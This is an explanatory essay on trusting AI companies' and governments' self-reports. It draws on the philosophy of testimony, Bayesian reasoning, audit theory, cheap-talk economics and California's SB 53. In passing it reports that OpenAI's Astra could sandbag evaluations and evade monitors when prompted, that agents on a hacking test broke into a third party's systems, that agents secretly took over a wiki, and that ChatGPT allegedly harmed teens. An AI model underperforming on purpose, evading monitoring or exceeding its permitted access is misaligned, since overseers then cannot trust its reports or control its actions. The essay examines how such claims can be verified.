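# Trusting what AI companies and governments say about themselves: evidence, accusations and independent checks

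## Institutional claims, trust and verification: the basic ideas

An institutional claim is a statement that a company or public body makes about its own conduct, products, tests or intentions. Examples include a drug maker's report of its trial results, a ministry's denial that its agents mistreated a prisoner, and an AI company's announcement that a new model is safe enough to release. People outside the institution rarely see the evidence behind such a statement, yet they rely on it when they take the drug, vote, or build a business on the model. Philosophers have long asked how far people should believe what they are told, and auditors, product testers, courts and parliaments have each developed practical answers.

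OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains a typical claim. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the post on September 1, two days before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. Its staff had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company still believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could go ahead with the release. The post gives percentages from OpenAI's own tests but doesn't include the tests or the company's monitoring records.

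A month later, Gioino (2026) reported an accusation in the Fortune article *We can't trust them completely*. Two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, say that many times at AI companies "internal safeguards have not been deployed". An ordinary reader cannot inspect that either. The two statements could both be true, since one is mainly about a released product and the other is about what companies run internally, although OpenAI had also described its internal safeguards. What should someone believe if they have only the statements?

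### Four kinds of claim

Some claims report a measurement. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, and reported that it refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the easiest kind of claim to check, because anyone with the same requests and the same version of the model could repeat the test. But a correct number can still mislead. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot that passes a safety standard covering only its cord, while the heating element goes untested. AI models are harder to test because they may behave differently during a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers told it to and pushed it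 to evade their monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Those results are still evidence, but weaker than they would be for a product that can't change its behavior when tested.

Other claims concern past conduct. OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. Computing logs, messages and staff memories would show whether it did, but the obstacle is getting access to them. In the same post, OpenAI said it believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This claim is much harder to settle because no log can show what would have happened. The company relied on testing those safeguards afterwards, so the claim's reliability depends on the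 quality of that testing.

Claims about internal procedures describe what an institution does routinely. OpenAI listed stricter isolation of its systems, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of the model's complete working, and an evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it. A visitor who finds all these measures in place learns only that they were in place that day. To check a procedure, someone has to read the rule and examine a sample of the occasions when it should have applied, including some when following it was inconvenient. Chan and Manning's accusation also concerns internal procedures and needs the same sort of evidence.

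Nobody can confirm a promise or a statement of intention on the day it appears. OpenAI ended its post with such promises, saying it would continue testing, share what it learns and "take the time" that safety requires. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that sets out the vocabulary industry uses for checking, distinguishes verification, which confirms the truth of a claim about existing events or results, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. Outsiders can, however, check whether the institution, or others like it, kept earlier promises. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported an outside review which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. That is a reason to expect less of the next promise, though it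 does not prove that the earlier ones were insincere when made.

OpenAI's main claim, that the safeguards are sufficient, draws on all four kinds and also involves a judgement. OpenAI judges sufficiency by its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. A reader could accept every figure in the post and still think the remaining risk is too high.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

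The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude that one party has towards another, and trustworthiness as a property of that other party. An institution is trustworthy in some matter if it is competent, honest and reliable in it, whether or not anyone trusts it. People can therefore misplace their trust, for example by trusting a fraud or distrusting a careful laboratory.

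To rely on something is to plan as if it will happen, even with some doubt. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when let down. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it fails, while someone who trusted a person can feel betrayed. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus something further, but they disagree about what that is. For Baier it was reliance on the other's goodwill. Russell Hardin thought it enough that the other party wants to keep up the relationship and so takes one's interests into account. Hardin's version applies more easily to a company, since a customer may count on honest test reports because a scandal would lose the firm business, without assuming any goodwill. Critics object that this describes only reliability.

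There is less disagreement about whether people can trust institutions at all. In *Public Trust*, Townley and Garfield (2013) argue that people can trust institutions as well as other people. They also note that someone may trust a colleague without finding her reliable, or rely on another while finding him untrustworthy.

Trust is usually described as A trusting B to do X, so the question "Do you trust OpenAI?" is incomplete until someone says what for. One might trust a company to copy a test score correctly but not to delay a profitable product. Trusting a company's honesty is also different from trusting its competence. In June, Anthropic (2026), another leading AI developer, corrected the published safety document for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had listed one category of risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the body of the document, and a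 passage on a benchmark described a grading change that the published scores did not yet reflect. Neither error suggests deceit, and the first made the company look worse. An honest institution can still give a wrong account of itself, and a reader who asks only whether it is lying will miss that.

Trust, as philosophers use the word, is hard to reconcile with checking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who monitors and constrains someone beyond a certain point trusts them less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* leaves open whether close monitoring rules out trust altogether. In arguments about companies and governments, "trust" usually means only being ready to believe a claim and act on it without checking it oneself. In that sense, a person can trust a company because somebody else has checked its claims.

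### Who does the checking

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not fully control. This is stricter than ISO/IEC's wording, which requires "objective evidence" and would allow a company to verify itself. The difference matters to outsiders because a company that picks the evidence can leave out whatever counts against it.

ISO/IEC sort checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself or something it supplies. An audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the company controls the consultant. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a customer testing a supplier's goods before buying. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest.

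Usage in AI is looser. ISO/IEC class consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside examination of the companies that build the most capable AI, counts testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States as third-party. The label matters little as long as readers know who controls the checker and what the checker stands to gain.

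Brundage and colleagues also describe why AI companies are hard to check. A company has the access needed to check its own claims but lacks credibility because it has an interest in the answer, while outsiders who may not share that interest often lack access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what can happen when a company gives outsiders access. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received early versions of an OpenAI model about three weeks before release. One version, with an outer layer of protection switched off for the test, rarely refused a class of hazardous requests that earlier models had always refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before the launch. The fault was real, but it was in a backup layer, since versions with the full protections had refused throughout. A statement that the product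 as a whole refused such requests would therefore have been true but would not have revealed the fault.

Third-party checks also have limits. SecureBio chose its own methods but depended on OpenAI for the versions it tested. One document may also mix sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, has sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the firm Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers who give outsiders non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding third-party evaluations amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

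### How much the evidence should move a reader

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change it, and the arithmetic is simplest in odds, which set the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false. A credence of 1 in 4 is one chance for and three against, or odds of 1:3. The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put the rule this way:

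posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before we see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after we see it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a company claims to have run a certain safety test, and a reader thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the claim is true. The reader then finds a document that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:3 by 3 gives 3:3, so the probability rises to one half. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 such claims, 25 are true and 75 are false. If documents of this sort turn up for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, they turn up for 15 claims in each group, so a claim with such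 a document is equally likely to be true or false.

A claim's starting probability can matter more than the evidence for it. The MIT slides give the example of a disease that affects one person in 15,000 and a set of eye features that are ten times more likely in people who have it. After a doctor sees those features, the odds of disease are still only about 1 in 1,500. Similarly, an unusual accusation or boast can remain improbable even after a striking document supports it. The natural starting probability is the base rate, meaning how often claims of that kind have proved true in similar cases.

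For most claims by AI companies, there are few past cases to count, so both the prior and the likelihood ratio take judgement, and two careful people may start with very different priors. If safe and unsafe companies are about equally likely to issue a press release, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not change anyone's estimate. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent, so five newspapers quoting one spokesman count as one piece.

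### Two ways to be wrong

An outsider can believe a false assurance, such as a company's claim that its safeguards were running when they were not. An outsider can also believe a false accusation, such as a claim that the safeguards were off when they were on. The first mistake usually harms users or bystanders, and the second usually harms the institution and its staff.

A reader who demands more evidence before believing an accusation will believe fewer false accusations but more false assurances. In 200 invented disputes, a company says its safeguards were on and a former employee says they were off, and each side is right in 100. A leaked memo supports the employee in 60 of the cases where the employee is right and, through forgery or misunderstanding, in 20 of the cases where the company is right. A reader who sides with the employee whenever there is a memo, and with the company otherwise,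 will believe 20 false accusations and 40 false assurances. A stricter reader also requires a second witness, and finds both memo and witness in 30 of the cases where the employee is right and 4 of the cases where the company is right. That reader will believe only 4 false accusations, but 70 false assurances.

Changing the standard of proof reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both. For example, an inspector who reads the logs might make only 5 errors of each kind. Withholding judgement in doubtful cases also helps, but a regulator who must grant or refuse a licence eventually has to decide.

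### Trust by default or trust that institutions earn

People who favour trust by default think one should accept what an institution says about itself until something counts against it, such as a contradiction, a credible witness or a run of broken promises. Philosophers have made general arguments for this view from the fact that nobody can check more than a small part of what they depend on. People who think institutions must earn trust give an interested party's word little weight until someone outside has tested it. Brundage and colleagues take this view of the leading AI companies. They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of firms "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries, and they want independent auditors to examine the firms' claims.

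Both camps change their minds in response to evidence, and after a long record of checks they may end up about equally confident. One person can also hold the first view about test scores and the second about promises. The camps disagree most about claims that nobody outside has yet checked. One camp would have believed OpenAI's September 1 claim that the safeguards were sufficient unless it knew of a reason for doubt, while the other would have waited for somebody independent to examine them.

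## Arguments for and against trusting institutions by default

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything one person tells another, from court evidence to a neighbour's remark about the weather. Even David Hume, one of the more demanding writers on the subject, held that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker, and the same disagreement comes up when the speaker is a company or a government.

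### Two views of testimony

Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge more recently, held that people may accept what they are told unless they have a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this a presumptive right. A hearer loses the right if she has a reason to think the statement false or unlikely and knows nothing that counters that reason (an "undefeated defeater").

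Reid compared testimony with eyesight. People believe their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought God or nature had similarly equipped them for conversation, with tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Burge argued that hearers may accept a statement they can understand unless they have stronger reasons not to, because such statements normally come from rational sources, and rational sources generally aim at truth.

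Hume and, more recently, Elizabeth Fricker argue that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Hume drew these reasons from experience of how often reports had matched the facts. Fricker requires reasons to trust the particular speaker on the subject and occasion in question.

Critics of a presumptive right to believe what we are told mainly worry that it permits gullibility. Someone who reads a post by an anonymous blogger may have no reason to doubt it, so the right would seem to let her believe it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but she also doesn't know how the aliens use words or whether they tend to be honest.

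Coady replied that nobody could meet Hume's standard. Someone trying to find out whether people generally tell the truth might check Alice's statement by asking Bill, and then check Bill's by asking Carly, but the checking would either lead back to Alice or never end. Nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of claims in history, medicine and biology in person, either. Fricker's version avoids much of this, since a person whose friend claims to have a new puppy can go and look at it. It has trouble with small children, who have not lived long enough to test their parents, and with the traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel. Fricker exempts children, and others who share her approach answer that the situation gives even the traveller some reasons to trust the stranger.

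### From speakers to institutions

Reid's argument applies poorly to organisations because a press statement does not come from anyone's natural inclination to tell the truth. Several people draft it, lawyers cut it, and the person who reads it out may not know the facts. A spokesman can be sincere and still be wrong because the staff who knew better never told him. Even a listener who is good at spotting liars would not detect the error by watching him, and some psychological research suggests that most people are not good at spotting liars.

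Some of an organisation's statements are safer to trust than a stranger's, because organisations keep written records, employ people who could contradict them, and can be penalised for false statements to investors or a court. Their lawyers probably make outright falsehoods rarer, but have less reason to object to a true statement that misleads, such as a coffee pot's safety certificate that covered only the cord.

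Whether default trust should extend from individuals to institutions depends largely on what counts as a reason for doubt. A stranger giving directions usually gains nothing by lying, while a company announcing that its product is safe gains customers if people believe it. If that interest is a reason for doubt, followers of both Reid and Fricker will want further evidence before accepting the announcement. If it isn't, default trust would mean accepting advertising. The sensible position is that an interest in being believed counts most against a statement when the speaker would make it whether or not it was true, and much less when a lie would soon harm the speaker more than it helped.

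Secrecy is a more serious problem for default trust than self-interest is. The presumptive right to trust what one is told assumes that a hearer has some chance of finding the evidence against a false claim. Some defenders of the right, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, require her to watch for it. But an institution that controls the records can keep that evidence from her however alert she is.

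Suppose that half of the claims of some type are true, and that no damaging evidence ever surfaces about the true ones. If evidence against a false claim surfaces 80% of the time, hearing none is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and should raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 83%. If such evidence surfaces only 10% of the time, hearing none should raise it to about 53%. The absence of contrary evidence is therefore a poor reason to believe a company's claims about its unreleased models, which few outsiders can check, though it is a fair reason to believe its stated opening hours.

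The positive-reasons view also needs revision. Almost everything an outsider knows about a company's record is testimony from reporters, courts and former employees. Applied strictly, Fricker's condition would leave outsiders unable to believe any institution about anything they could not inspect. A workable version would require only that the reasons not rest on the institution's own word, which is close to the ordinary idea of independent evidence. This version also allows for people learning most things as members of a community of knowers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a central theme for Fricker's opponents.

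Some philosophers combine the two views. In one version, if the speaker is reliable, the hearer needs only enough evidence to make belief not irrational. This may well be right about when a belief is justified, but it offers little help to someone deciding what to believe, because she cannot directly observe whether the speaker is reliable.

### What trust puts at risk

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines trust, to a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People need help looking after most of what they value, and anyone close enough to help is also close enough to do harm. Trusting someone means letting them take care of a particular thing, with some discretion about how. Baier applied this to artificial persons such as firms and nations as well as to individuals.

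Discretion lets a surgeon, a plumber or a ministry pass off bad work as an honest judgement that turned out badly, so the person who trusted them may go on trusting and suffer further harm. AI developers exercise similar discretion when they decide that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, on behalf of people who will never see the reasoning. Baier thought reasonable trust required good grounds for confidence in the other's good will, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting the opposite. Fricker and Reid disagree about whether that second, weaker condition is enough.

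Trust in Hardin's sense is a belief based on the other party's interest in keeping up the relationship. Beliefs depend on evidence, so nobody can trust out of duty or because a minister asks them to. Hardin concluded that most citizens know too little about the officials who govern them to trust government in this sense. At most, they can expect it to keep behaving as it has. His account also suggests asking whether an institution would lose by letting a particular person down. A company that would lose by failing a regular customer may lose nothing by failing a bystander who never buys from it and may never learn who caused the harm.

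The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to the common complaint that society needs more trust, because some of that trust would be misplaced. In *Trustworthiness Before Trust*, she argues that people should ask how to measure trustworthiness in specific, practical matters instead of how to restore trust in general. The evidence is usually complex and incomplete, and public-relations staff may have made it look better, so she says that measuring trustworthiness well is "not a matter of finding guarantees or proofs". She doesn't recommend general suspicion either, because suspicion also needs particular reasons. On her view, a survey showing that the public distrusts AI companies would be no evidence of whether the companies deserve it.

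### Whether "trust, but verify" contradicts itself

Ronald Reagan made the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" famous during arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. One objection is that a person who verifies is not trusting. Annette Baier's account of trust seems to support this objection. In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (1991), she called trust "an alternative to vigilance" and described trusting someone on a matter as seeing no need, for a while, to check how they are doing.

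The words "for a while" and "on a matter" allow for both trust and checking. Baier observed that people normally trust others with some things and check them on the rest. A client who queries every move his builder makes will probably lose the builder, but he can still compare the bill with the contract. Checks can also come later. Baier described trust as being willing to delay the accounting, which implies that the person trusting still expects one. So the proverb is contradictory only if it means trusting and checking the same thing at the same moment. If trusting a company only means acting on its claim without checking it oneself, there is no contradiction. A regulator can accept a company's safety figures for today's decision and send an inspector next month.

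The remaining practical problem is deciding which checks to make and when. Baier thought it would be offensive to make a surprise visit to check on a babysitter, but sensible to arrange a phone call during the evening if the babysitter was new. The arranged call is more polite, but also easier to prepare for. A person who trusts an ally to defend him against missiles has the same problem on a larger scale, and Baier considered the timing of such audits one of the really hard questions.

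### What checking costs

Checks take money and time, and critics argue that they can also damage what they are meant to protect. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the best-known case in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors who could not judge surgery or teaching directly looked instead at the organisation's own quality-control systems, and managers responded by building systems that auditors could examine. In the worst case, everyone produces the right paperwork and feels reassured, but nobody has learned whether the patients got better. Power was interpreting a social change and did not measure how often this happens, but his point is a good reason to ask whether an auditor examined the work or only the procedures around it.

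In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill made the related complaint that officials often choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure. Professionals then work to the indicator and spend time on record-keeping that they could have spent on patients or pupils. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work prepared for Britain's national assessment of university research, she thinks that well-meant rules to enforce transparency and accountability can undermine trust. She favours communication that the audience can easily assess. For example, a patient can do more with a hospital's death rate for each operation than with a thousand pages of its procedures, even though publishing the procedures may be more transparent.

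Baier gave an example of how rules can replace judgement. University administrators who must cut spending sometimes cut every department by the same share, whatever its needs. The decision is predictable, easy to defend and would pass an audit for equal treatment, but Baier thought it usually showed that nobody had considered what the university needed.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether control also makes people less willing to work. They paired participants as a "principal", who stood for an employer, and an "agent", who stood for a worker. The principal first decided whether to let the agent choose any level of effort from 0 to 120 or to impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 depending on the treatment. The agent then chose a level of effort, which cost the agent and benefited the principal. If all agents were selfish, they would give 0 when free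 and exactly the minimum when controlled, so imposing it would always leave the principal better off.

Most agents instead gave less effort when the principal controlled them. Principals who left agents free earned more than those who imposed a minimum, and the difference was statistically significant for minimums of 5 and 10 but not 20. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the control as a sign of distrust.

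A strong control can reduce total giving less than a weak one. In an invented example, three of ten agents would give nothing if left alone and seven would give 30 each, for a total of 210. A minimum of 5 makes the three give 5 each, but the other seven take offence and drop to 20, so the total falls to 155. If the minimum is 20 and the seven again drop to 20, the total is 200, because the three now give 20 each instead of 5.

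Later results give less support to the idea that control backfires overall. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012. It rates the outcome as mixed, though the replication largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist. In a variant of the game that participants played ten times, principals could choose between two minimums. Average effort rose with the level of control, and principals earned most by choosing the higher minimum. Some participants played in a laboratory and others over the internet, where they were more anonymous to each other. Agents in the laboratory responded more warmly than those online when the principal chose not to control them, and control worked better online.

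Evidence from real jobs is mixed. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, researchers had 693 workers extract information from sports pictures. Before a second batch, some workers learned that they would lose their payment if they marked more than 8 of the 20 pictures as unreadable. Their performance fell by 5.5% relative to the other workers, and by 20.5% on the hardest third of the pictures. The workers who had spent more time on the task beforehand accounted for the drop. But the researchers had deliberately chosen a control that a lazy worker could evade by typing in false answers, so the experiment isolated workers' resentment of the control and left out most of its benefit. *Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?*, which uses data from nearly 3,000 households, found little support for such negative effects, even though workers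 did reciprocate.

None of these experiments tested verification, in which one party makes a claim and another checks it. Falk and Kosfeld's principals restricted what agents could do, so their result counts more against crude targets than against inspecting a company's logs. The comparison between laboratory and internet experiments weakly suggests that an outside auditor with no personal tie to the staff would cause less resentment than a suspicious manager. The Mechanical Turk result matters more for designing checks on AI companies, because the most valuable safety work is often difficult and hard to count, and the people who do it may already care about it. A rule requiring a certain number of completed tests could lead them to run easier ones.

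### Moving trust to someone else

Even a society that accepted all these burdens could not check everything, because every check relies on trusting someone. An auditor who reads a company's logs relies on the engineers who set up the logging and on the makers of her own software. The public relies on the auditor, or on a second auditor if one reviews the first. Coady's example of Alice, Bill and Carly describes the same kind of chain. Baier asked which locksmiths, guards and accountants are trustworthy, and remarked that a burglar could have no better cover than the police force or the security business.

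People who favour default trust can conclude from this that even the most determined sceptic ends up exercising the presumptive right, because somewhere along the chain a hearer has to accept a person's word without having tested it. That seems correct, but it shows only that people must trust someone, not that they must begin with the party that has most to gain from being believed.

Verification means trusting the checker instead of the party that made the claim, which is worthwhile when the checker has less reason to deceive. Suppose 100 companies claim to have passed a test and 30 of them did not. If an auditor detects four in five of the false claims, the public believes 6 of them instead of 30, though it still depends on the auditor's honesty and skill. If the auditor simply copies the companies' figures into a report, all 30 false claims remain and now have the auditor's signature.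 An auditor who depends on the company for fees or evidence may leave any number between 6 and 30.

Shifting trust from a company to an outside checker can also reduce how much a customer has to take on trust. A customer who takes a company's word that its product is safe relies on the company's honesty, competence and judgement. If an engineer has tested the product, the customer only has to trust that she ran the tests properly and reported what happened. Using several checkers with different interests is safer still. A rival firm, a trade union and a government inspector might each want to mislead the public about a factory, but they would seldom want to mislead it in the same direction. However, the extra checkers add little protection if they all rely on the same records supplied by the factory.

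Someone else could always check the checker, but in practice people stop when another check would be more trouble than the mistakes it is likely to find.

### When to ask for a check

A rough calculation shows where that point lies:

value of a check = probability that the claim is false × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided

A hospital thinks a supplier's claim has a 5% chance of being false. Acting on a false claim would cost the hospital $1 million, and an independent test has an 80% chance of detecting one. The test is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $1 million, or $40,000. If the possible loss were $100,000, it would be worth only $4,000. The hospital should pay for the test if it is worth more than its price plus any harm from delay, exposed secrets or disruption to the work of the people tested.

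How much proof to ask for depends on the stakes as much as on the supplier's honesty. When the stakes are high, a hospital can reasonably demand proof even from a supplier it thinks well of, and the supplier has no reason to take offence. It can accept an unknown company's word about the colour of its packaging, because a mistake there would matter little.

Secrecy makes a claim more likely to be false, because people who do not expect to be caught have less to fear from lying, and fewer colleagues outside their group can correct their honest mistakes. It also makes a check less likely to reveal anything, because the checker may not get to see the relevant records. An outsider can therefore have a strong reason to check a very secretive institution's claims but no worthwhile way to do so. It then makes sense to demand access first, and to treat a refusal as a reason for caution unless the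 institution has a good reason for it, such as protecting patients' privacy or details that would help an attacker.

How far to trust an institution by default depends on whether its mistakes can be reversed as well as on how large they are. If a mistake would show up quickly and could be corrected, it is reasonable to trust now and audit later, accepting an occasional letdown so that work can go ahead. This doesn't work when the harm is irreversible, because a later audit can only establish who was to blame. A misprinted benchmark score in an AI company's safety document can be corrected after publication, but a claim that a model's safeguards will stop it from attacking a power grid needs to be examined before release, even if the company has been honest so far.

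A company left to decide for itself will tend to pay for too little checking of this second sort of claim, since much of the loss from a false claim would fall on other people. Doubting the company often doesn't protect those people, because the model affects them anyway. A customer has more choice about how to use the model. For example, a hospital that cannot test a model in time can keep it away from diagnosis and use it to draft appointment letters, where a false assurance would do little damage.

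## How much an institution's word about itself is worth

When nobody outside can check a claim in time, people have to decide how much to trust the institution's own word. A denial is usually very weak evidence of innocence. If 99% of innocent institutions deny an accusation and 90% of guilty ones do too, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. A reader who was 50% confident that the institution was innocent should be about 52% confident after the denial.

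The same reader would learn much more from a failure to deny than from a denial. In this invented example, only 1% of innocent institutions stay silent or confess, compared with 10% of guilty ones, so this raises the odds of guilt from even to 10:1. The effect would be smaller if many innocent institutions kept quiet on their lawyers' advice.

The wording of a denial can also matter more than its existence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute from September. Unnamed OpenAI employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks about AI agents taking over the wiki, and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI then denied that any company lawyers had pressured them. Both statements could be true, because the employees accused executives and the denial covered only lawyers.

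### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, nobody can check it, and nobody will punish the speaker if it is false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing.

Suppose a regulator decides how widely a company may use a new model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator wants this number to equal the model's safety level, which only the company knows, while the company wants it to be 0.1 higher. The company can't credibly report an exact safety level, because if the regulator believed such reports, a company with a model at 0.5 would report 0.6.

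A vaguer report can work. If the company can say only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", and all safety levels are equally likely, the regulator responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.2 would like a permission of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does best by honestly saying "low". A company at 0.4 wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so it honestly says "high". As the gap between what the two sides want grows, the reports have to become vaguer, and once the gap reaches 0.25 they carry no information.

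A company's unsupported word is worth more on subjects where the company and its listener want the same thing. An AI developer and a hospital both want to avoid software that crashes during surgery, so the hospital can probably believe the developer's warning about crashes. A safety regulator has much less in common with a developer that would like to release its model almost regardless of the risk, and it learns almost nothing from that developer's statement that the model is safe enough.

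### When silence implies the worst

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that if a company can't lie, because others can check whatever it says, it can't hide bad news by keeping quiet either.

Suppose five companies have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Outsiders know the scores but not which company has which, so they assume that any company that hasn't published its score has the average score of all those that haven't. The company with 90 publishes so that people don't take it for a 50. That lowers the average for the rest to 40, which gives the company with 70 a reason to publish too.

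| Scores of the silent companies | Score outsiders assume | Next company to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | none |

Only the worst company stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

AI developers don't behave like this. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no published data from third-party tests. With so many developers disclosing nothing, we can't assume that any one of them is silent because its results are the worst.

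One reason is that publishing has drawbacks, such as giving ideas to competitors or evidence to people who might sue. If these drawbacks were equivalent to losing 25 points for each company in the example, the companies with 90 and 70 would still publish. The company with 50 would gain only 20 points over the assumed 30, so it would stay silent along with the two below it. Outsiders would then rate it too low and the worst company too high.

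The argument also assumes that outsiders know the company has the information, but a company that never ran a test has no result to hide. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all four happened in June but that OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. Anyone who read its silence in July as concealment of those three would have been wrong. Customers also have to notice the silence and care about it, and probably few people choosing a chatbot do.

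A company's silence about a result is most informative when the company clearly has the result, could easily publish it and normally would. If a developer reported its score on a safety test for three models in a row but leaves it out for the fourth, readers should suspect that the score got worse.

### Making false statements costly

A statement is better evidence if a guilty institution would have a lot to lose by making it. Suppose the risk of punishment halved the share of guilty institutions that issue denials in the first example, to 45%. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.1 to 2.2, and a denial would raise a reader's confidence that the institution is innocent from 50% to about 69%.

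Precise, dated claims are worth more than vague ones like "we take safety extremely seriously" because others can disprove them. For example, a single log could refute "our monitoring covered every internal copy of the model on August 1". A company that publishes its data takes a bigger risk, since anyone can redo the analysis. Reputation also deters lying, but only if the truth would come out while the company still needs people's trust. A start-up that must raise money this month may not worry much about what investors will think of it in three years.

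The law can also penalize false statements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bans developers of the most capable models from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). "Materially" means, roughly, in a way that could affect someone's decision. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that the ban also covers what a large developer says about following its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage such risks. Failing to follow the framework can bring a penalty too, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

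Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's misprinted risk rating. It also means the state may need to find out what people inside the company knew, which is one reason the law's whistleblower protection matters.

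A fine of this size won't by itself deter a large company. If a false assurance would bring forward a launch worth $50 million, and the company thinks the state has a 10% chance of proving the lie, the expected fine is at most $100,000. But several false statements could lead to several fines, and a public finding that the company lied might cost it far more in lost business.

SB 53's ban on false statements does not cover ordinary claims about whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers. States can challenge those claims under their consumer protection laws, and on October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in a state court. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions,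 gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while it did these things. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

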